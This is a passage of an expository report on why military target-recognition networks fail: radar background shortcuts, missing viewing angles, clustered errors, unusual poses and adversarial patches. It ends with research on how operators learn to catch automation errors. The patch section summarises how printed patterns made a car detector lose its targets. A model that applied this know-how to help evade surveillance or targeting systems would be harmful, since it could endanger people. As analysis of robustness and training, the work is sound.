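| Chance | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background figure, Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-pixel image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. On ATRNet-STAR it was right 63.3% of the time, about 25 times chance. The vehicles there are not always centered, so the position of the black square might have revealed the answer. To check, Shaya trained a network on the outline of the square alone, and it was right only 5.2% of the time.

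A probable reason for the high figure on the newer collection is how its standard test divides the images. Liu and colleagues put a random 70% into training and the rest into testing, although the drone had imaged each parked vehicle many times from neighbouring directions. Many test images must therefore show ground that also appears in the training images, so the network can recognise the parking place. Vehicle shadows might also have contributed by reaching beyond the square. A truck three metres high casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long when the radar points down at 15 degrees, and the 80-pixel square probably covered only 10 to 12 metres of ground. But shadows probably did not supply most of the 63.3%, because the background-only network should then have kept some of its skill in new places, where trucks cast shadows too.

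In the new-scene test, networks train on sandstone and bare soil, then label vehicles in the city, factory and woodland. The background-only network's accuracy fell from 75.6% on held-back images of the training scenes to 6.9% in the new ones. With full images, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. The ground had misled the network in the new scenes. When Shaya hid the ground outside the square, accuracy there rose by eight points to 30.8%, and it rose in all three scenes.

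These eight points are the best evidence that the shortcut causes errors. The background-only scores are weaker evidence because Shaya trained those networks on images without the vehicle. They show how well a network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone, but a network trained on images that include the vehicle may rely less on the ground.

The ground also explains only a small part of the fall. A network shown only the square around the vehicle still dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%, so most of the fall came from changes inside the square. Some of those changes may still have been in the ground, since a typical vehicle filled only about a third of the square. But the new scenes also changed how the vehicles looked. Liu and colleagues describe factory buildings whose shadows hide vehicles, and trees whose echoes fall on top of them. The top of a tree is nearer to the radar than its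 base, so it appears shifted towards the radar and can cover a vehicle in front of the tree. A trainer could well think of scripting a miss under trees, but she'd be less likely to script a case where a vehicle in plain view is mislabelled because the soil beneath it is new.

More training on radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X is a foundation model, meaning one trained on a large general collection before being adapted to a particular task. It learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya expected that it might rely more on the vehicle than a network trained on photographs would. With the vehicle removed, however, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt, although the two scored almost the same on full images. Filling in hidden parts may have taught it terrain particularly well, but Shaya has not tested this.

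In new scenes, SARATR-X got 16.8% right on full images and 26.1% on vehicles alone. It scored below ConvNeXt, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order with a different training procedure, so the ranking is weak evidence of which network is better. The best network for ordinary radar images in Liu and colleagues' study reached 33.6%, and no network in either study came close to recognizing targets reliably in new scenes.

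When a recognition system mistakes one truck for another because of the ground around it, the error is not a strange one, since the label is not far wrong. A person would still have trouble catching it on a radar screen. Belloni and colleagues say that an untrained person cannot tell the targets in these images apart.

All of this evidence comes from benchmarks. MSTAR contains images from the 1990s of military vehicles on grass, and ATRNet-STAR contains images of civilian vehicles that the researchers parked for the purpose. The developers of fielded weapons may have far more varied images and may combine several sensors, and outsiders cannot run a background-only test on their models. The benchmarks establish that a network can score well while much of the information available to it lies outside the vehicle, and that a standard test score does not reveal this.

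### Angles missing from the training images

A radar image also changes with the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points. The truck that casts an 11-metre shadow at 15 degrees casts one of less than two metres at 60 degrees. The brightest points move as well, because different surfaces face the radar.

Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested each network on the angles left out of its training. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of the number of angles, so the amount of data could not explain differences in accuracy. Average accuracy at the omitted angles was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Networks trained on a single angle reached 83% to 89% at that angle.

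Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only at 30 degrees got 71.0% right at 45 degrees, while one trained on images split between 15 and 30 degrees got 63.9%, apparently because it had fewer images at 30 degrees. Shaya leaves open whether more angles would help if there were plenty of images at each.

Liu and colleagues provide a partial check, because they trained their larger networks on all the available images from 15 degrees, more than twice as many as Shaya used. Their ConvNeXt reached 63.2% at 30 degrees and 45.1% at 45 degrees, a few points better than Shaya's, but its 21.3% at 60 degrees was no better.

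Accuracy varied widely around these averages. With a gap of 15 degrees, it ranged from 37% to 73% depending on which angles were involved, and steep angles were the hardest. An operator therefore could not reliably estimate the aid's error rate from the size of the gap alone. Turning the vehicle can reduce accuracy even more than tilting the view. When Liu and colleagues trained networks only on vehicles facing within one 60-degree sector and tested them on the other directions, the best network got 29.0% right. When they switched to a different radar frequency band instead, the best network got 89.2% right. Someone scripting failures from intuition might have expected the change of band to cause more errors than the change of direction.

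### When the library is nearly complete

Developers of military recognition software are more likely to lack images of a few vehicles from certain angles than to lack an angle for every vehicle. An army can fly its radar over its own trucks as often as it likes, but it may have images of an enemy's new carrier only from steeply above.

Shaya imitated this situation by dividing the 40 vehicle types into four groups of ten. In each run, one group had training images at only one angle, while the other thirty types had images at that angle and a second one. The network then had to label all the vehicles at the second angle. Repeating the run for each group let Shaya compare the result with networks trained without any images from the second angle.

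The fuller library made the missing vehicles harder to recognise. With training at 15 degrees and testing at 60, a network got 22.4% of them right when no vehicle had images at 60 degrees, but only 9.0% when the other thirty did. For a gap of 30 degrees the figure fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and for 15 degrees only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

Shaya's explanation is that the network used the viewing angle as a shortcut. Every training image from 60 degrees showed one of the thirty vehicles, so the network learned to associate a steep view with those thirty. At the largest gap, it labeled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as one of the thirty. It was wrong on 91% of the images of missing vehicles, so nearly all its wrong answers named a vehicle from that group, compared with about three quarters if it had guessed at random.

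At the second angle, the network still labeled the thirty familiar vehicles correctly 69% to 86% of the time. An operator who had watched it do this would have some reason to trust it at that angle, but it would then label the unfamiliar carrier as a familiar vehicle. Shaya calls this a confident misidentification, although the published results count labels and do not include confidence scores. Shaya proposes that software compare the angles in its records and refer the image to an analyst when they differ greatly.

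### The Air Force test

A US Air Force test suggests how misleading a recognition program's confidence scores can be. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in remarks reported by Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had been trained on images of a single surface-to-surface missile, which one sensor took at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it images from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

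The case is valuable because it involved military targets and a military developer, and such results seldom become public. But it rests on a spoken summary by a general, who did not say how many images were used or how the program calculated its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the angle may not have been the main cause. Military Times, which dates the case to 2021, later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", whereas the original article describes an experimental program in a test.

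If the figures are roughly right, an operator who relied on the scores would have done worse than one who ignored them. A trainer who scripts wrong labels with low scores, reasonably assuming that the aid will score hard cases lower, would teach the operator to trust these errors.

Defense One's article also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, who attributes such failures to training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. A driverless-car developer can send a car out to collect the missing data, but the Air Force can't easily photograph a Chinese or Russian missile launcher from every side, so gaps in its training data are likely to last.

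### Errors that arrive together

Errors caused by a new scene or angle also differ from most scripted failures because their cause usually affects every vehicle in view. In Shaya's experiment, the full-image network was wrong on about 3% of images from the training scenes and 77% of images from the new ones, a difference that an average error rate would hide.

An invented example shows how much it hides. An aid labels twenty vehicles in each scene and is wrong on 10% of them overall. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of ten or more in the same scene is:

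P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(20,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20

This comes to about 0.000007, or 7 scenes in a million. No operator would ever expect to see one.

Now suppose the errors have a common cause. In one scene out of eight, the ground is unlike anything in the training images, and the aid gets 80% of the labels wrong. In the other seven, it makes no mistakes. The average error rate is still 10% (80% divided by 8), but an operator will see ten or more errors in about one scene in eight.

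A crew using the aid with independent errors would see about two mistakes in every scene, a constant reminder to check. About a quarter of crews using the aid with clustered errors would see no mistakes in their first ten scenes, since 0.875¹⁰ is 0.26. Those crews would have good reason to trust the aid when they reached a scene with sixteen wrong labels.

Clustering also makes checking more effective. In a bad scene, an operator who examines two vehicles carefully will find at least one wrong label about 96% of the time. If she knows that errors cluster, she can treat the first one as a warning about the remaining eighteen vehicles and stop relying on the aid until she has left the area, rather than correcting that one label and moving on, as she would if she believed errors were independent.

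If a trainer sets only a failure rate and the simulator scatters the failures evenly over the session, the operator practises handling isolated errors but not errors concentrated in one scene. The trainer could script concentrated errors just as easily, with seven clean scenes and one in which most of the labels are wrong, without knowing what about the ground had misled the network.

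## Errors caused by unusual views, odd scenes and adversarial patterns

A drone's video camera gives a more familiar picture than radar, but networks that work on photographs and video have their own weaknesses. In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested the recognition software of the time on familiar objects turned to unusual angles, rooms containing an out-of-place object, and ordinary photographs that a standard network had misclassified. The software did far worse than expected from its benchmark scores. Newer models have closed much of the gap, though not evenly.

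### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 3D computer models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, to test Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. They first rendered each object from 36 ordinary views. The network classified 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs, so rendering alone did not make the objects harder to recognize. When they then placed and rotated each object at random, the network was right 3.09% of the time for the typical object, the source of the often repeated figure of 97% misclassified poses. Many of the labels were absurd. Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, lists a bobsled, a punching bag and a parachute among the labels given to vehicles.

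No user would meet the 97% error rate, because the random poses included objects that were upside down or so far from the camera that they looked small. The network's correct answers came mostly from close views. A more worrying result for an operator is that a turn of eight to ten degrees from a pose the network recognised could be enough to produce a wrong label.

Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3 each misclassified at least 99.4% of the poses that it got wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, also failed on 75.5% of them. A crew that ran a second network as a check would therefore have gained little on these images. The errors also clustered by view. When Alcorn and colleagues tilted 15 four-wheeled vehicles through the same range of poses, Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 in 83% of the poses. Adding the misclassified poses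 to the training images did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same classes.

People easily recognize objects in unusual poses if they have time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 51 objects, upright and rotated, to 24 people and five of the most robust vision networks. They had to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%. The networks scored 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects, taking about two seconds per answer. When the image disappeared after 40 milliseconds, their score fell to 69.8%, about the same as the networks'.

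The comparison was partly biased against the networks, because the researchers had picked about half the rotated images for having fooled another network, EfficientNet. On the half that EfficientNet got right, the five networks still averaged only 80%. In an earlier study by Abbas and Deny, EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. That test is not directly comparable with the one from 2018, where the error rate was 97%, but the two results differ too much for either to be quoted as the error rate of neural networks in general.

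Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7% on the rotated objects, close to the human score, while GPT-4o got 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%, slightly below chance. These models are now two years old. Their results show that networks can handle unusual poses, but that a buyer could not have assumed a capable model would. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested nine widely used vision models and still found gaps in their robustness to viewpoint. Some of its difficult views would also be hard for a person, such as a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure.

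As with radar, whether a view is unusual depends on the training images. A view from directly overhead may be normal for an aid that learned from aerial video, but an overturned carrier in a ditch may be unusual even for that aid.

### Objects that change the labels around them

A network can also mislabel an object because of something elsewhere in the picture. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector on each version. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. Detection of other objects also changed. A chair became a couch, and the boxes around a cup and some books disappeared. In some cases the elephant was nowhere near the affected object.

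One cause is that a detector labels an object using information from the whole rectangle around it, and often from outside that rectangle. Rosenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a half-hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle did not correct the label, but when they also blacked out the pixels inside it that were not part of the cat, the label became "cat". When they then filled the area outside the rectangle with random noise, the label became "dog". In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, Tsotsos explains that by the last layers of such a network, a feature in any location can interfere with any output. People confused by a scene look again at the part that matters, which most detectors of the time could not do.

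The researchers measured how common the effect was by moving pasted objects across 29 images in small steps. They matched the detector's boxes before and after, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below half, with missing or relabelled boxes lowering the average. This happened in 20.6% of positions, but in only 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered no part of another. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering, which any trainer would think of. The other cases are stranger, and would correspond to a tractor driving into one corner of the frame and changing the label on a carrier in the opposite corner.

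Pasting leaves sharp edges that no camera would record, and these may have caused some of the errors. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using only unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures that internet users had tagged, ran ResNet-50, a standard network, on them and discarded those it recognised. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. The researchers then filtered these further to vary the types of error and picked out 80 clear ones by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. They chose the classes so that mistaking one for another would be an egregious error, such as calling a Persian cat a candle.

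A different network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of these photographs correctly, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The background caused some of the errors, as when snow led to the label "shovel", but it did not explain others. The label jumped between unrelated classes on different frames of a swimming alligator, and networks labeled other images of the alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

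Large models now come close to that human estimate on ImageNet-A. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large vision model of the same name, reports 86.9% for that model and 89.0% for a competitor. It also reports that a detector built on the model was as accurate on images in six unfamiliar styles and conditions as on ordinary photographs. But on ObjectNet, another collection of deliberately difficult photographs, the full model scored 79.0% and its smallest version, about 300 times smaller, scored 50.9%. An aid that has to run on a drone's own computer may be closer to the smallest version.

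ImageNet-A contains photographs that fooled a network from the 2010s, so a high score on it does not mean that strange errors have nearly disappeared. If someone repeated the filtering with a 2025 model, the new collection would contain that model's errors, and the model would score close to zero on it by construction. The researcher would probably have to go through more photographs to fill the new collection than the original one required.

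*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe scenes in words and finds that the latest ones make fewer errors of every type, including missed, misidentified and invented objects. The only type that remains significant is relying on different parts of the image than people do when describing it. Objects in the wrong setting also remain a concern, and *ORIC* (2025) is a benchmark that tests vision-language models on them.

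### How an adversarial pattern works

Adversarial patterns, unlike the causes described so far, are designed to produce errors. They work because a network adds up tiny contributions from a very large number of pixels.

Suppose a network's raw score is 4 for "armoured carrier" and 2 for "truck", so that the carrier leads by 2. For small changes to the image, the change in this lead is roughly a weighted sum:

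Δ = Σ wᵢ δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change in the brightness of pixel i, and wᵢ is how sensitive the lead is to that pixel. A 200 by 200 image has 40,000 pixels. Suppose every wᵢ has a size of 0.01, positive for some pixels and negative for others, and every pixel becomes brighter or darker by 0.01, or 1% of the full range. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about 0.02. If each change has the sign that reduces the lead, they add up, and the lead falls by 4. The truck is now ahead by 2, although nobody looking at the image would see a difference.

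This is why networks can cope with a lot of random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern. In the best-known example, published in 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added such a pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Researchers disagree about why networks are so sensitive to changes that people ignore. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reviews several hypotheses and calls the question open. One hypothesis is that training images contain faint regularities that help to predict the class, so a network learns them, but a slight change to the image can reverse them. This would help to explain why a pattern made for one network often works on another trained on the same data. It would also make adversarial patterns similar to the gravel and grass that networks use as shortcuts.

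### Patterns on vehicles seen from the air

An enemy can rarely edit the pixels inside a drone's camera, so he has to put a pattern on or near the vehicle. The pattern has to work from a distance, at an angle and in changing light, and one that does is usually conspicuous. The error it causes can still seem strange, because people see the pattern but think it irrelevant, as when a car with a colourful sheet on its roof is obviously still a car.

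Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, measured how much of the patches' effect remains when they are used outdoors. They trained YOLOv3, by then an old detector, on overhead images of cars, then attacked it to make cars disappear from its output rather than to change their labels. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what an enemy could expect against an unknown military system.

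In the digital test, Woo and Lee inserted the patterns into existing images. The detector's mean average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds the cars without drawing false boxes, fell from 56% to between 6% and 11%, depending on where the pattern was. They also tried random patterns in the same positions and concluded that the drop came mainly from the design of the adversarial ones. The detector's confidence scores support this conclusion, since the adversarial pattern on the roof cut the average score for a car by 73% and the random one by 29%. The precision figures support it less well. A random pattern on the roof reduced precision from 56% to 20%, and the adversarial one reduced it to 6%, so a random pattern was enough to cause nearly three quarters of the loss.

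For the physical test, they printed the patterns, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. They then compared the detector's average score with and without the pattern:

score ratio = mean score with the pattern / mean score without it

A ratio of 1 means no effect. In the street below the building, a pattern on the roof gave ratios between 0.20 and 0.34. Patterns on the ground around the car, which had cut the scores most in the digital test, gave 0.43 and 0.75. Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof pattern being more consistently visible. In the car park, the roof pattern gave a ratio of 0.21 in shade but at least 0.5 in direct sun, whereas in the street the results in sun and shade were not consistently different. In earlier research that Woo and Lee review, the camera was another source of variation,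 because different cameras process the same scene differently.

Whether a car vanishes from an operator's screen depends on the detector's normal score for it and the software's display threshold, as well as the ratio. If the detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and the software displays boxes above 0.5, a ratio of 0.34 lowers the average score to 0.31 and the box will usually be missing. With a ratio of 0.75, the average score is 0.68 and the box stays. Scores also vary from frame to frame, so a box with a score near the threshold could flicker as the drone circles, which an alert operator might notice.

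The evidence is limited to three cars and one old detector. The results apply only to ordinary cameras, because a printed pattern works through its colours, which a radar does not record. The tests still show that digital results are poor predictors of outdoor results, since even the ranking of the patterns changed.

### How far human and network errors coincide

Scripts based on a trainer's own sense of what is hard to recognise will be fairly realistic if networks fail on the same images as people. Accuracy doesn't settle this, because two observers who each get 20 images in 100 wrong may have missed the same 20 or entirely different ones. Researchers use a measure called error consistency:

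κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. c_exp is the share to expect by chance, which for accuracies p₁ and p₂ is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If an operator and a network are each right on 80 of 100 images, chance alone gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and four of the network's 20 errors fall on images that the operator also got wrong. If they share ten errors, c_obs is 0.80 and κ is 0.375. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

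In the experiment on unusual poses, Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of people who had seen the image for 40 milliseconds. The examples suggest that this may be because the networks relied on details and the people on overall shape. Networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while people missed a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade.

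Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and networks on images with blur, noise, low contrast and other distortions. They sorted 65 conditions by how much each lowered human accuracy, to compare errors at similar levels of difficulty. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. Vision-language models came closest across the range of difficulty.

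The results also partly support intuition. On moderately distorted images that a person and a model both got wrong, several models chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as another person would. Xu and colleagues call such images "false leads", because the distortion suggests the same wrong answer to people and machines. If a blurred carrier looks like a truck to a trainer, the aid may well label it a truck too.

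Under heavy blur, by contrast, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks, an older but still common design, fell almost to zero. Blur is one of the first causes of error a trainer would think of, but she could still be wrong about which vehicles the aid would miss. Only four people saw each condition, and the images showed everyday objects, so the exact values may not hold for military vehicles.

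### Whether real errors differ from scripted ones

Real errors do differ from the ones that trainers are likely to script, but more in some respects than in others.

| | Failures scripted from intuition | Errors measured in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cause | Usually dust, distance or cover | Often the same, but sometimes nothing noticeable or something that seems irrelevant |
| Relation to human difficulty | Close | Partial; people's errors match other people's better |
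| Clustering | Usually scattered at a set rate | Often grouped by scene or view |
| Confidence | Whatever the trainer writes | Lower for errors on average, with confident exceptions |
| Repeatability | Identical whenever the trainer wants | Usually identical for the same image, but may change with a small change of view |

Scripted and real errors differ less in confidence than the overconfident program in the Air Force test might suggest. For the typical object in the pose experiment, Inception-v3's median score was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so a script that gives wrong labels low scores would have been right on average. But a display threshold of 0.5 would have hidden more than half the correct labels for such an object, and Alcorn and colleagues found errors with scores of 0.7 or more across the whole range of poses. Software that tries to flag a model's likely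 errors has a similar weakness. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that every method it tested did much worse on ImageNet-A.

A scripted wrong label normally stays on the screen until the script ends, but a real one may disappear when the drone moves a few degrees around its circle, or change to a different wrong label, as it did for the alligator. An operator could learn to treat a changing label as a warning, but she will not learn this from a simulator whose labels never change.

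Trainers can fairly reply that many real errors are ordinary. In Woo and Lee's digital test, simulated rain, fog and changes of light reduced the detector's precision from 56% to 34% without any adversarial pattern. A random covering on the roof reduced it more, and covering also explained most of the disturbance from pasted objects. A trainer would script all of these failures. An aid with a short list of classes can also produce few absurd labels. And if newer models lose their strange errors faster than their ordinary ones, scripts based on dust and distance will become more realistic.

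The strength of this reply depends on the share of an aid's errors that are strange, which overlap studies don't measure directly. An image that people find easy may still have an obvious cause of error, such as a tarpaulin that covers half a carrier but leaves its gun in view. Developers could estimate the share for their own aid by saving its errors over several months and showing the images, without the aid's labels, to operators who had not seen them. They would count the errors where the operators recognised the vehicle at once, saw nothing that might have misled the software and thought the aid's answer absurd. Scripts would cover most of what operators meet if these were 2% of all errors, but would leave out a large part of it if they were 30%.

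## Whether practice with one kind of failure prepares operators for another

Practice with scripted errors caused by dust may also prepare an operator for an error caused by gravel. No published experiment seems to have measured this kind of transfer from one cause of recognition error to another. The closest evidence comes from process control, where people practised with one failure of an automated aid and then encountered another, and from flight simulators, where pilots faced emergencies that differed from their drills.

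### Missed faults and wrong diagnoses

In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised with an aid that missed faults became much better at noticing the next missed fault, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A simple measure of the benefit is the share of errors that practice removes:

reduction = (error rate without practice − error rate with practice) / error rate without practice

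For missed faults, the fall from 80% to 18% is a reduction of 77%. For wrong diagnoses the reduction was about zero.

The result for wrong diagnoses is less secure than it looks, because the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, after both groups had seen it miss two faults. The test therefore compared students who had more experience of missed faults with students who had less. The first nine faults allow a cleaner comparison, because the aid handled them all correctly and only the students with practice had seen it fail. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, so having seen the aid miss faults had not made students check its diagnoses more carefully.

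The two kinds of error also seemed unrelated within individuals. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had missed no more faults than students who rejected it, and had monitored the system just as closely while the aid was silent. A weak link might not show up among only 23 students, but the result counts against the idea that training builds one general habit of checking.

Researchers on warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting on a warning when the system gives one, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when the system is silent. An operator complies with a recognition aid when she accepts a box, and relies on it when she ignores the parts of the scene that have no boxes. Researchers disagree about whether the two are independent. Bahner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust of one function spread to others.

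The students may have had good reason not to extend their suspicion from the alarm to the diagnoses. During practice the aid missed two faults in ten, but every diagnosis it gave was right. An attentive student would conclude that the alarm was unreliable and the diagnoses were dependable, which was true of the practice session. Bahner and colleagues consider this ability to tell functions apart desirable, because people need it to trust each function as much as it deserves. But it also means operators can learn something false from the failures that a course leaves out. If every scripted failure is a false alarm, as in the Army study, operators also see an hour of evidence that the aid never misses a carrier.

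The students took the test on the same day as their practice with the aid. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process, with an automatic repair system that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. In a three-hour test a week later, the system missed one fault and misdiagnosed another. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered the wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did.

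This is the same gap as in the spacecraft experiment, with a longer delay and almost twice as many people. There was no clear difference between people who practiced with missed faults and people who trained with a perfect system, so the result does not show that this practice made people worse at catching wrong diagnoses. The three groups began the test with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during it. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that two courses had the same effect even though they prepared people for different failures.

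### A second failure of the same kind

Practice helps more reliably when the next failure is of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students in the spacecraft simulation with an aid whose only failures were wrong diagnoses. The aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half the students and correct for the rest. After five or twenty more diagnoses, all correct, the aid gave every student a wrong one.

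Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. This 78% reduction is almost the same as the one for missed faults in the other experiment, though the agreement is partly luck. If one more of the students who had seen a failure had made the error, the difference would no longer have been significant at the 5% level. All 88 had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, so the benefit came from experiencing a failure rather than from knowing that one was possible.

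An early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail early trusted it much less at first, but their trust slowly recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. They looked up 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure.

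In these experiments, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for no visible reason, which may have helped the practice carry over because students could not learn to check only in certain conditions. In that respect, the failure was more like a strange error than a vehicle mislabelled in a dust cloud would be. Scripts that leave out the cause of a failure might therefore build a broader habit of checking than scripts that include one. This is an inference, because no students practised with failures that had a visible cause.

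Bahner, Hueper and Manzey found that exposing some of their 24 participants to rare failures in training made them significantly less complacent. Even so, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

Some people follow a wrong diagnosis even after checking it. In the experiment with 88 participants, eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped some of the readings they needed to check it, and the other five had opened them all. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five could not report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

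Manzey and colleagues found signs of the same problem in an earlier experiment with 56 students. Eighteen followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although eleven of them had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no extra time on them.

A course could produce this behaviour by accident. If an instructor gives credit for zooming in on a vehicle, a trainee may learn to zoom in and then accept the label anyway. The researchers' method of detecting the problem would also work in a simulator. The instructor could pause after a check and ask how many wheels the vehicle had, or whether it had a turret.

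### Wrong advice and absent advice

Wrong diagnoses caused more errors than missed faults did in the week-long experiment, and other research suggests that this difference is general. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied what happened when a previously perfect decision aid first failed, either by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more than missing advice did. People given wrong advice can accept it instead of working out the answer themselves, as they must when they get no advice.

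Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no aid at all. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. Correct advice helped them considerably, but with wrong advice they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in command and control decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific option.

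A recognition aid that prints "armoured carrier" beside a box gives operators a specific answer, which may be wrong. Taking the aid away for part of a session, like the map-and-compass practice that Michael Hay recommends for soldiers, prepares operators for the easier failure, in which the aid gives no answer. They need this practice because they have to identify the vehicle themselves after rejecting a label, but it gives them no experience of rejecting one.

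A missed carrier differs from both wrong advice and a lost aid. The operator receives no advice about the carrier, but she does not know that any is missing because the aid is still drawing boxes elsewhere. Most of the students without practice did not notice the first missed fault, so people cope much more easily with a missing answer when they know it is missing. Trainers would therefore need to script misses while the aid otherwise appears to work normally.

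### Practised emergencies at an unexpected moment

Pilots have long practised scripted emergencies, but research suggests that this practice can fail to carry over even when the failure is familiar. Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, both as these events appeared in training and when the pilots were not expecting them. The pilots responded more slowly to the unexpected versions and carried out the correct procedures less well, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

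*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a 2025 study of trainee pilots, cites the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407. When the aircraft unexpectedly stalled, the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic safety system, the opposite of what pilots learn to do in a stall. It is impossible to tell from one crash how much surprise contributed, but the crew's response is consistent with the simulator results.

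Casner's pilots did less well although only their expectations had changed. A trainee in a simulator knows that something will probably go wrong, since that is usually why he is there, whereas an operator in the sixth hour of a quiet shift does not expect a failure. This difference would remain even if a script reproduced a network's errors perfectly. Sessions without failures would reduce it, but simulator time is expensive and instructors may be reluctant to use it for uneventful flights.

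### Varied practice and an unfamiliar emergency

In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands published an experiment on whether less predictable practice would help pilots in a situation they had not practised. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Each completed 14 practice runs, about half an hour in total, in which either an engine or the rudder failed. Ten of the pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated much the same runs several times. At the start of each pair of runs, the other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the researchers also varied the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind.

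Both groups then took off from an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. During training, these failures had occurred separately. When one engine is weak, the stronger one turns and rolls the aircraft. The pilot can counter this with the control surfaces only while air flows over them fast enough, which in this aircraft meant flying above about 80 knots. Slowing down to land and then adding power makes the roll worse. The pilot can avoid this by keeping speed up or by descending more steeply with little power.

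The researchers also tested both groups on an emergency unrelated to uneven power. The airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and the pilots had to work out that the instrument was wrong.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
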